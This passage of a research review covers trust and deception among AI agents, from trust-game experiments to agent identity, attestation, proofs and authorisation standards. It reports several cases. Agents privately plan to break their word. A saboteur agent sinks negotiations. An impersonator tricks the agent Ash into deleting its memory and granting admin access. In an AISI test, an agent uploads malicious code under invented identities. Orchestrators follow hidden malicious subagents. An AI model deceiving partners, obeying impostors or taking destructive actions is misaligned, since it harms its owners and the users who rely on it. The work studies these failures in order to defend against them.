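GPT-5.1 checked little and earned the most in all six versions of the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the least in all six. In the versions in which D failed, 84% of GPT-5.1 agents survived, compared with 44% of Flash agents. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody had submitted a password. Chen argues from this that forcing agents to check one another as much as possible would not make them safe.

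The argument depends heavily on the rules of the game, in which somebody dies whenever the team hesitates. An agent that turns down the stranger's payment offer just misses a small saving. Where refusing loses so little, Flash's caution would look much less foolish. But Chen is right that some real tasks have deadlines. The ranking of the middle models also depended on how the partner, D, performed. When D was perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79, almost matching GPT-5.1's 3.80. When D failed in the first two games, Gemini's score fell to 1.92, while Sonnet's fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

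The samples are small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the perfect partner. A larger problem for studying deception is that D gains nothing from a wrong answer and can't hold back wrong answers until its teammates have stopped checking. Dropping 85% of checks after a few good games is efficient with a partner like D, but it is also the kind of behavior that the exploiting strategy in Han, Perret and Powers's simulations was designed to take advantage of.

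### When a check is worth buying

Chen's measure also can't be used to distinguish sensible trust from laziness, because it has no standard for how much checking would have been right. Chu and Huang (2026) provide one in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, using 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or replace it. Each scenario specifies how partners perform and the cost of every action, so they could calculate the best choice at each step.

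GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 57% to 82%. A common mistake was buying tests that cost more than they saved. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by 0.046 on average. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to buy no test, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the models bought in these scenarios, 61 would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result could have led to a better decision.

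The same models missed ways to learn that would have lowered their total costs. Suppose a traveller has two advisers who recommend different routes. Booking both routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser, because a bad route matters less. But if she books both and arrives safely, she doesn't know which adviser was right. In Chu and Huang's version, relying on one adviser reduces the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In the 15 scenarios with this structure, Sol always chose the informative option, while Sonnet 5 chose it once. Sonnet 5 was therefore learning too little despite checking too much, and someone who only counted its checks would have thought it was just being careful.

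Accurate information about the partner's reliability didn't solve this problem. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. The importer's agent could also estimate p correctly and still make the wrong decision.

### Asking a model whom it trusts

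Asking an agent how far it trusts a partner would be much easier than watching what it does. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues tested whether the answers are a meaningful measure of trust. They tried three ways of making one model trust another: letting the two make small talk for three exchanges, giving the first model a ready-made transcript of a friendly conversation, or describing an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration, in its instructions. They also combined the instructions with small talk. Including all the variations, they tested 24 treatments.

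They then measured trust in three ways:

- **A questionnaire.** The trustor answered 18 questions that psychologists use with couples, about whether the partner is dependable and predictable and whether one can have faith in it.
- **Investment games.** The trustor decided how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to hand to the trustee, which could return some of the proceeds.
- **Persuasion.** The trustee argued against the answer that the trustor would normally give, on 434 disputed factual questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. The researchers reused the same argument for each question in every treatment, so a better argument couldn't explain a difference.

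Friendly talk made the models easier to persuade. On the factual questions, the trustor changed its answer 16 to 18 percentage points more often after small talk, averaged over the three models. The style of the talk made little difference, and the effect was about 17 points even when the trustee had no instructions on how to be friendly. Combining small talk with instructions that described a mentoring relationship raised the rate by 25 points, though neither gave the trustor any evidence that the trustee was right.

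The questionnaire scores were a poor guide to the other two measures. Their correlation with investment ranged from −0.54 to −0.04, and with persuasion from −0.34 to 0.13. At −0.54, the treatments that most raised the trustor's stated trust in its partner tended to do least to raise its investment in the $1,000 games. With only 24 treatments, most of the weaker correlations could be due to chance, but if stated trust were a good sign of trusting behaviour, all the correlations should have been clearly positive.

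The comparison was with a model that had had no conversation, so an unfriendly chat of the same length might also have made the model more changeable. The experiments never paired different models. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, were already old when the work appeared in 2026, so the 17-point difference may not hold for current ones.

Newer work also finds a mismatch between words and behaviour. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained on flattering and unflattering descriptions of AI users. The version trained on unflattering descriptions scored lower on a trust questionnaire, but both trained versions sent more money than the original model in a trust game with a $10 budget and no information about the other player's record. One other model, OLMo, behaved more as its training would suggest, sending a stranger $3.40 after the flattering descriptions and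 $1.10 after the unflattering ones.

So an operator that wants to know whether its agent is too trusting should test it with bad deals from friendly strangers, because asking the agent would probably reveal little.

### People with artificial partners

People often have to decide whether to rely on an artificial partner. For years, experiments seemed to show that they cooperate less with machines than with one another, a difference researchers call the machine penalty. The penalty could mean that people don't trust machines, or that they exploit machines they trust to cooperate.

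Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, separated these by asking participants what they expected their partner to do. They recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, once and for real money, with a human or an AI agent. In the trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. By the reliance rule, the first player should hand over the decision if the chance of a fair response is above 30/70, or about 43%.

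The Americans cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with humans. The earlier study had found that they expected both kinds of partner to be about equally cooperative, so distrust wasn't the main reason. They felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people in Japan would exploit machines too, though perhaps less.

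Other experiments do find distrust. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 62% of participants trusted an AI in a trust game and 73% trusted a human. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with the AI and 57% with a human. Participants rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, which the researchers think explains part of the gap. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) reports almost no overall gap, with cooperation rates of 49% and 52%. But among participants who refused to cooperate, those playing against an AI were more likely to expect their partner to cooperate and to exploit that.

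The two explanations call for different remedies. Better evidence that an agent is honest might reassure a person who doubts it, but an exploiter would also learn from it that the agent is safe to cheat. An agent that people exploit needs some way to protect itself. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated game in which players could contribute to a common fund. Letting players reward one another, or punish one another, increased cooperation with partners they believed were machines, but the machine penalty disappeared only when players could do both.

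An agent's personality also affects how much people cooperate with it. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played a game with AI agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personalities. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners did, even though these agents sometimes broke promises made before the game. The cooperative agents got less cooperation, perhaps because people saw no risk in cheating them.

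People also misjudge what machines contribute. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, ran a game with 246 participants in groups of six. Each player had 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account fell short of 120, the players had a 90% chance of losing everything they had kept. Some groups mixed three humans with three artificial agents, and nobody knew which were which. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the 15 human players thought the humans had contributed more, though the agents had contributed very slightly more. With so few people, the exact percentage doesn't mean much.

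In other groups, each person chose or configured an agent to play for them. About 87% of these groups reached the target, compared with two-thirds of the groups in which people played for themselves. Most participants who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though they had seen the agents do well. They may have trusted the agents too little, or they may just have liked playing.

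### Talking to the machine first

The machine penalty may be fading, at least when people can talk to the machine. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory. Most played with GPT-5.2 and knew it. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. That rose to 84% when they could chat with the AI once before the first round, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point.

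A comparison group chatted with a human partner before every round. People cooperated about 8 points less with the human than with the AI, a difference at the edge of statistical significance that was no longer detectable by the last three games. So there was no sign of a machine penalty, but because no group played with a human without chatting, the experiment can't show that conversation removed one.

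People's strategies differed more between human and AI partners than their cooperation rates did. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human, while the most common with the AI was to cooperate whatever the partner did. That strategy fitted 40% of players facing the AI and 15% of those facing a human. These estimates are rough because partners seldom refused to cooperate, which left few chances to see who would retaliate. People kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

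Trusting GPT-5.2 was a good choice in this experiment because it opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and was seldom the first to refuse. Participants never met an agent that talked just as pleasantly while waiting for a good moment to stop cooperating. Trusting such an agent in the same way would hurt them.

A partner's behaviour seems to affect people's cooperation more than whether the partner is an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the group's behaviour predicted people's cooperation, but telling them that a member was an AI did not. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a few very simple programs that always cooperated sustained cooperation among self-interested people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that AI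 doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken human cooperation. The mixed results above are consistent with that conclusion, so a designer who wants to know how customers will treat a particular agent probably has to test it with those customers.

### Partners that want to mislead

A few recent experiments give language models partners that have a reason to deceive them. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiate over a project such as a new building, and a deal needs four of their five votes. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail but has to sound like an ordinary bargainer. The same five agents negotiate 20 times. After each negotiation, every agent gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and it carries only these scores into the next negotiation.

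The honest agents were good at spotting the saboteur, but this didn't help them much. By the fifth negotiation, 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method, ranked it last. Every negotiation had a possible deal that suited all four honest agents and that they could have passed without the saboteur's vote. But when the agents saw their trust scores without advice on how to use them, about half or more of the negotiations ended without a deal, and no version did reliably better than agents with no scores.

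The agents' reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. Some trusted the partner who had proposed a deal but held out for a better one. Others expected the saboteur to reject the deal and concluded that the deal would fail, although they could have outvoted the saboteur.

Advice on how to use the scores helped one of the two main models, Grok 4.1 Fast. Its advised agents reached a deal in up to 68.5% of negotiations in one setting, compared with 45.5% for agents without scores. To find out whether the advice had simply produced better scores, the researchers gave advised agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed. Agreement still rose by 17 to 31 percentage points, so the unadvised agents had the information and weren't using it. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed more accurate scores than Grok but gained less from them. Chu and Huang found the same gap between knowing a partner's reliability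 and acting on it.

The saboteur is an easy deceiver to catch because it does harm in every negotiation. It never helps the group first in order to betray it later, and it can't come back under a new name.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, gave agents more freedom. Five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent makes a private plan, announces an action, hears the others' announcements, acts, and then scores its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. All three models broke their word often in some games and seldom in others. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 62% of cases in one game and never in another. In the games where models broke their word most, they had privately planned more than 90% of the breaches before making the announcement.

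In a game in which diners split a restaurant bill, Claude agents all broke their promises in the first round but mostly kept them afterward, and their average trust in one another rose, as it should have, from 1.0 to 2.9. But breaking a promise can also help the other players. In the same game, agents running Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which was better for everyone. An agent that counted only broken promises would have avoided these good partners.

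Two further studies show how hard it can be to tell a lie from a mistake. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent earns a fee when a user delegates a task to it, and it can exaggerate its chance of success. If it fails, the user can't be sure whether it lied or was unlucky. Where the agent should in theory always bluff, a language model bluffed about 72% of the time, apparently because it overestimated how much one failure would hurt its reputation. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), some agents try to cross a simulated New York efficiently while others, with hidden identities, try to talk them into routes past advertising billboards. Both sides adapt their strategies over repeated rounds. The travellers learned to be somewhat selective about whom they trusted but remained easy to persuade.

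*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) goes further in tracking trust over time. It tests 18 models as customer service agents with a reason to hide what a customer is owed. The customer's trust starts at 0.85, 0.50 or 0.20 and falls when the customer catches a lie. But a fixed formula sets the trust level, so the experiment tests the agents' deception and provides little evidence of how well a language model would decide whom to believe.

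### A test against a patient deceiver

None of these experiments tests whether a model trusts the right amount when its partner is choosing the best moment to betray it.

| Experiment | Can the partner choose when to betray? | How the experiment measures trust | Does it compare choices with the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | No, a script decides when it errs | Paid checks | No, only with the same model without memory |
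| Chu and Huang | Seldom, since most partners just make mistakes | Decisions to rely, test, help or replace | Yes |
| Sarker and colleagues | Partly, but it wants every negotiation to fail | Trust scores and votes | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes, any player can break a promise | Trust scores | No |

A better test would give the partner something to gain from betrayal and let it estimate how often the trustor checks. It would also include honest partners that fail just as often, because otherwise a model could pass by distrusting every partner that ever fails. Suppose the importer sends 100 payments through a partner, 95 of them worth 20 and five worth 1,000. A careless partner that misdirects five payments at random loses 345 on average, while a thief that misdirects only the five large ones takes 5,000. Both handle 95% of payments correctly, so a trustor that only counts failures will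 treat them the same.

The test should score what the trustor does. Mirsky and colleagues recommend judging success by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, and the same standard works for agents. The test should count the money lost to thieves, the fees for unnecessary checks and the good deals refused. Refusing should cost little in some versions and a lot in others, so that a model can't do well just by being bold, as GPT-5.1 perhaps did in the escape room. Partners should be able to fake some of the checks, and some partners should be able to return under a new name.

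It would also need many more runs than Chen's ten. If a model falls for a given trick 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

The hardest part would be calculating the right answer. Chu and Huang could calculate it because their partners follow known rules, but the best response to a deceiver depends on how the deceiver will respond in turn. A tester could instead use many different deceivers, including some trained against the model under test. Using only one would be risky because a trustor's score depends partly on which deceiver it faces. When Sarker and colleagues swapped saboteurs between models, honest agents identified the saboteur running Gemini in 97% to 99% of assessments and the one running Grok in 89% to 96%.

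## Proving whom an agent acts for and what software it runs

A trustor can't reliably tell a careless partner from a patient thief by watching it, so it may want other kinds of evidence. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the possible grounds for trust between agents into six kinds: claim, brief, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. The table uses plainer names for claim and brief.

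| Basis of trust | What the trustor relies on | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description (claim) | The agent's own profile of its skills and policies | Good faith, or that somebody will expose false profiles later | An agent can write anything about itself |
| Endorsement (brief) | A credential, which is a signed statement by an issuer about the agent | A careful issuer and a firm link between credential and agent | The credential can outlast the good conduct it describes |
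| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what ran or what happened | Somebody can specify the task and check it | An agent can prove that it followed a harmful policy correctly |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct | The agent minds the loss, and somebody can establish fault | One theft can bring in more than the deposit |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier partners | Names last, and raters are honest | An agent can save its betrayal for a large job |
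| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Designers can identify the dangerous actions and block them | The agent can do harm through the channels that remain open |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would let agents find one another through self-descriptions and credentials, but require proof and a stake before any action that could do serious harm. For small, reversible payments, they recommend signed requests, narrow permissions, durable receipts and a small refundable bond. They based these recommendations on a comparison of designs and did not measure each mechanism's overhead or how much misconduct it detects.

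Unlike the other five, constraint makes an agent's honesty matter less. For example, if an agent can refund at most $200, lying won't let it steal $2,000.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives an example that calls for several of these at once. Agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A says that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the right server. B has only A's word for this. A may be lying, a hidden instruction in an email may have hijacked it, or it may have mistaken a failed step for a successful one.

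### Who is asking

An agent that identifies people by name is easy to fool. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, their own files and access to the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, belonged to a man named Chris. After Ash refused a researcher's request, the researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, and refused again.

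The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicions, so it judged the sender by the name and the tone of the messages, and followed the impostor's instructions. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations, and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but not with messages sent by email.

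Digital signatures work on any platform. A's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The private key produces a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If somebody changed $120 to $1,200 after the message was signed, the check would fail.

A signature still doesn't show who holds the key, so B also needs a credential in which an issuer it trusts links the key to A and A's operator. B then makes four checks:

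1. The issuer really signed the credential.
2. The credential hasn't expired, and the issuer hasn't revoked it.
3. The key named in the credential signed the refund request.
4. The request is recent and B hasn't already acted on it, since an eavesdropper could otherwise send a copy and collect a second refund.

A credential's reliability depends on its issuer. Hu and Rong warn that an issuer may be careless or compromised, and that slow revocation lets a bad agent keep a valid credential. The credential's value also depends on what it covers. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its name, skills and contact details. Version 1.0 lets the card's owner sign it, which shows who wrote the list but not whether it is accurate.

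An operator can replace everything running under an agent's name, so B can predict little about how A will behave from knowing that A sent the request. But B does know whom to pursue if the refund turns out to be a fraud.

### Who authorised the refund

Even if B establishes that A works for the shop that sold order 81, A may not have authority to issue refunds. Many systems check authority with a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it. If the shop gives A such a credential for its payment system and A passes it to a helper agent, the helper can do everything in that system that A can, and so can anyone who steals the credential.

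The safer design is a chain of grants, each no broader than the one before. In Ghosh's example, Alice authorizes A to refund up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If she lets A pass the authority on, A can give a helper a grant for up to $120 but not for $300. B checks every grant back to Alice and rejects the request if any grant allows more than the one before it.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, argue that a system for authorizing agents' actions should remain secure even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. They therefore use ordinary code, placed between the agents and their tools, to decide whether to allow each action. In a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked helper with a bearer credential could take all of them, while one with a narrowed grant could take an average of 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios. Each decision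 took about 2.6 microseconds, and the system accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered credentials.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product built on the same principles, but the main result doesn't depend much on trusting them, because a helper can't do more than its grant allows if the code enforces the grants. In their own tests, a thief who could pass for the agent that owned a stolen grant was able to use it, so a narrow grant is only as secure as the identity check behind it.

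They also found that, by default, none of three popular toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limited what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so whoever builds the agent has to add those limits, and some builders presumably never do.

After something goes wrong, an investigator may need to know who passed the job to whom. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, consider a thief who steals the key of a helper agent's operator and signs a false record that another agent's operator gave the helper the job. This record would pass if only the helper's operator had to sign, so Liu and Yu require both operators to sign. In a small test with real agents, tasks took an average of 813.1 milliseconds with this evidence and 770.8 without it, so they took about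 5% longer with it.

None of this stops A from misusing the authority Alice gave it. Her grant limits each request, and B's fourth check stops copies of the same message. But the grant's terms would still allow A to write a second request for $120 within the hour. To catch this, B would have to notice from its own records that order 81 had already had a refund.

### Which configuration is running

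*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model. It discusses attestation as a remedy. Attestation is technical evidence of which software ran or what it did, usually signed by hardware or a separate service.

The hardware version depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for the refund would go like this:

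1. When A's software starts in the sealed environment, the processor computes a hash of the code and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Engineers call this one the measurement.
2. B sends A's machine a random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. B checks the manufacturer's certificates, the random number, and whether the measurement matches software that B approves of.

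The random number keeps A's operator from replaying a report it saved before changing the software.

B has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. It also needs a reference value to compare with the measurement, and someone must have examined the software behind that value. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) argues that attestation is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it. Nobody can yet reliably judge what an AI model will do by examining its billions of weights, the way an engineer can by reading a payment program. A matching hash shows that A runs the same model as last week, which helps only if B had reason to trust last week's model.

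The sealed environment also covers only part of an agent. In the typical design that Forough and colleagues describe, it contains the model, its local memory and its passwords, but not outside tools or data stores. Some chips can't extend the protection to the graphics processors that run large models, though Nvidia's H100 can. The measurement describes the software at launch, so it stays the same if A later reads an email containing a hidden instruction.

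*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check closer to what B needs. Just before the agent's model runs, the system compares the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions with the approved versions, and blocks the run if anything differs. The system exists only as a simulation, and it doesn't examine the underlying machine, so it wouldn't detect a tampered host.

Even partial attestation would help with the reputation laundering that Hu and colleagues worried about, in which an operator changes the system but keeps the name. Customers could see that the software had changed and treat the old ratings with suspicion. But attestation doesn't settle which changes should count, and if the measurement leaves out the agent's notes, an attacker can plant false memories in them without changing the measurement.

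### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. A's operator can use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the model's weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how an operator can prove which model it ran. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that prevents it from switching models later. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. The verifier can check a sum without redoing it by sending the operator a series of random challenges. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, or 20 for about a million terms. An operator that cheats will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in some round.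 For steps that aren't sums, the operator proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed beforehand.

Checking such a proof takes a few seconds at most. Producing one has been the obstacle, because the operator has to account for every intermediate number, in a kind of arithmetic for which AI chips weren't designed. These are some reported times per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

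| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34–0.47 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | about 0.02 s |
| Attestable (the vendor's own figure) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 s |

The Sable figure follows from the proving time per parameter in *Sable* (2026), which reports that its system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for a model of the same size. Some of that gain comes from a newer graphics processor, and Sable doesn't yet hide the model's weights. FlashProve, another recent system, hides them with a similar proving time per parameter in use.

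If A read 2,048 tokens before asking for the refund, zkLLM would need more than 13 minutes to prove that step. At 0.02 seconds a token, the proof would take about 40 seconds, which is too slow for a conversation but probably fine for a refund. In March 2026, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* still described zero-knowledge proofs as prohibitive and hardware attestation as the efficient alternative. Hardware attestation is still faster, but "prohibitive" now looks too strong for proving a single important decision.

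To reduce the computing required, a buyer can check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. With the paper's method, the operator commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, and a partial check could miss a change elsewhere.

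Even a complete proof would show only that the approved model wrote "Alice approved this", not that Alice approved the refund.

### Whether the events happened

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), is meant to close that gap. A separate service, the signer, holds all the keys and keeps a log that A can't write to. A's tool calls go through the signer, which records them. For important calls, another program runs the tool and reports the result. Under PCM, that report counts as evidence, as do records of people's approvals, but any result that A reports counts only as A's claim.

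The signer combines the hashes of all the records, two at a time, until a single hash represents the whole log, and then signs that hash. To show that a record belongs to the log, A sends B the record and the few other hashes needed to recompute the signed hash. For a log of a million records, A sends 20 hashes. B can check all this without contacting anyone, and it marks each of A's claims as proven, unproven or failed.

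It is hard to decide what a record proves. For example, A could ask Alice for permission to read a file, name that action "refund-81-approved", and then show B her genuine approval to make it look as if she had approved a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the question she was answering, and the action the question was about. An early version also accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 request. Ghosh found this flaw in testing and added a rule that the approval must cover the actual request.

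The final test used 926 messages from real runs of the system, of which 712 contained a lie and 83 were ordinary and honest. Ghosh compared PCM with models of other protocols, built from their published specifications.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 | Honest messages accepted, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 | 83 |
| The sender's signature on each web request | 682 | 83 |
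| Whether the cited records are in a public-style log (SCITT) | 550 | 83 |
| Signed payment mandates (AP2) | 504 | 67 |
| All three of these checks together | 365 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69, and 12 more with a warning |

Checking signatures catches few lies because a lying agent signs its own messages. The mandates in AP2, a payment protocol that Google developed with PayPal and others, record what a user authorised. Checking them catches most lies about authority but none about whether tests ran or files exist, which the mandates were never meant to cover.

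PCM accepted another 76 lies with a warning that some claim was unproven. If B ignored the warnings, it would believe 86 lies, or 12%. Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the lies, so the 1.4% that PCM accepted outright isn't an estimate of how often it would fail against inventive attackers.

All ten of the lies it accepted outright relied on true but outdated records. In five of them, tests passed, somebody changed the code, the tests then failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. PCM can show that something happened but not that nothing has happened since. In the refund case, a genuine record that A fetched the order at nine doesn't show that nobody refunded it at ten.

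The overhead is small. A message with one claim is 4.2 to 6.1 kB, about 7 to 13 times the size of the bare request, and B needs about a millisecond to check it. A may have to wait about a second for the signer to cover its latest records.

The larger weakness is the signer, because anyone who controls it can invent any records. If A's operator runs the signer, PCM protects B against a hijacked or confused agent but not against a dishonest operator. The importer worried that the stranger's operator might be the thief, so the importer would need an independent party to run the signer.

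### What the standards cover

Published standards already cover several parts of proving whom an agent acts for and what software it runs. Most come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose documents carry RFC numbers. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives the status of the attestation documents.

| Standard or proposal | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
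| RFC 8693 | Exchanging a credential for one that lets an agent act on someone's behalf | Published |
| RFC 9421 | Signing web requests | Published in 2024 |
| RFC 9334 | The general design of remote attestation | Published in 2023, for information only |
| RFC 9711 | A format for attestation evidence | Published in 2025 as a proposed standard |
| RFC 9943 (SCITT) | Logging signed statements | Published in 2026 |
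| Two IETF documents on attestation results | How a checker reports its findings to others | Still drafts in May |
| Model Context Protocol, authorisation rules | How agents get access to tools | Revised in July |
| A2A 1.0 | Messages between agents, with optional signed cards | Published by its own project |
| AP2 0.2 | Signed mandates for payments | Early version, with no delegation between agents |

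The published standards would let A's operator sign the refund request and present attestation evidence in a common format. But Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and tools against eight requirements for delegation between agents and found that none met all eight. They also found no standard way to combine the standards and tools so that each grant of authority is narrower than the last, short-lived, tied to one agent and enforced outside the model.

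US government work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for comment, proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a November conference session on NIST's next steps. An operator that wants to give its agents verifiable identities today therefore has to choose and combine standards itself, and its partners may choose different ones.

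### Valid signatures on false claims

Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment", and AISI's July 2026 test illustrates this. As far as anyone has reported, the agent that uploaded malicious code and invented a supporter for it was an unaltered copy of Mythos 5, running with the instructions AISI had given it. Attestation would have confirmed this at every step. The agent could also have signed the messages from both of its false identities with valid keys, since nothing prevents one agent from holding two keys.

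An agent can even treat a signature as evidence for a false claim. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave a coding agent 72 choices between two software packages. In each pair, one publisher's description contained a false statement about the rival, for example that its developers had stopped working on it. The agent chose that publisher's package all 72 times. When the package also carried a valid signature, which showed only that it came from its publisher, the agent chose it 69 times, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

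Models vary widely in how easily this fools them. Across eight versions that Louck and colleagues tested, the success rate ranged from zero to 100%, and on a further 13 agents it averaged 50.7%.

Their remedy is to check whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim, which often doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. A publisher may describe its own package but not announce that a competitor's is dead, and the registry already records who owns each package. Removing sentences that failed this check cut the success rate on the 13 agents to 10.3%. In the refund case, B would accept a statement about Alice's approval only from Alice or from a service that recorded her answer. The check doesn't help when agents lie about themselves, as a deceptive agent offering a service mostly will.

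### When a verified name makes things worse

People and models both give weight to a familiar name, so verifying the name may increase their trust more than the evidence justifies. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a test called TrustFork. An orchestrating agent has a task, such as freeing disk space, and can change files only by delegating to four subagents. Three of them serve the user, and the fourth has secret instructions to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more authority. The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent, sometimes a false one, which may show its model, how advanced that model is, or whether it comes from the orchestrator's own model family.

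In one task, the user asks for a clean-up with an installed tool that deletes every cache directory on the machine. The orchestrator gives the job to a subagent labelled as a member of its own family, and that subagent runs the tool. Another subagent checks the tool only after the deletion.

The test covered 16 combinations of orchestrating model and agent software. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48% to 100%.

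That average applies only to runs with a contradiction, and many runs had none. Of 27,826 valid runs, 760 ended with the risky subagent still in control after another had contradicted it. The rate also predicts harm poorly. Among the eight models tested with the agent program OpenCode, the two from the Kimi family had the highest rates, 92% and 100%, but the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task. TrustFork is stronger evidence that orchestrators weigh conflicting advice badly than that they usually cause disasters.

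The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels. But in the examples Mao and colleagues describe, the mix of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

They then tried two remedies with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three agent programs. One remedy hid the labels, and the other attested that the labels were genuine. Higher scores mean more harm at the end of the task.

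| Agent program | Labels as normal | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check forced first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
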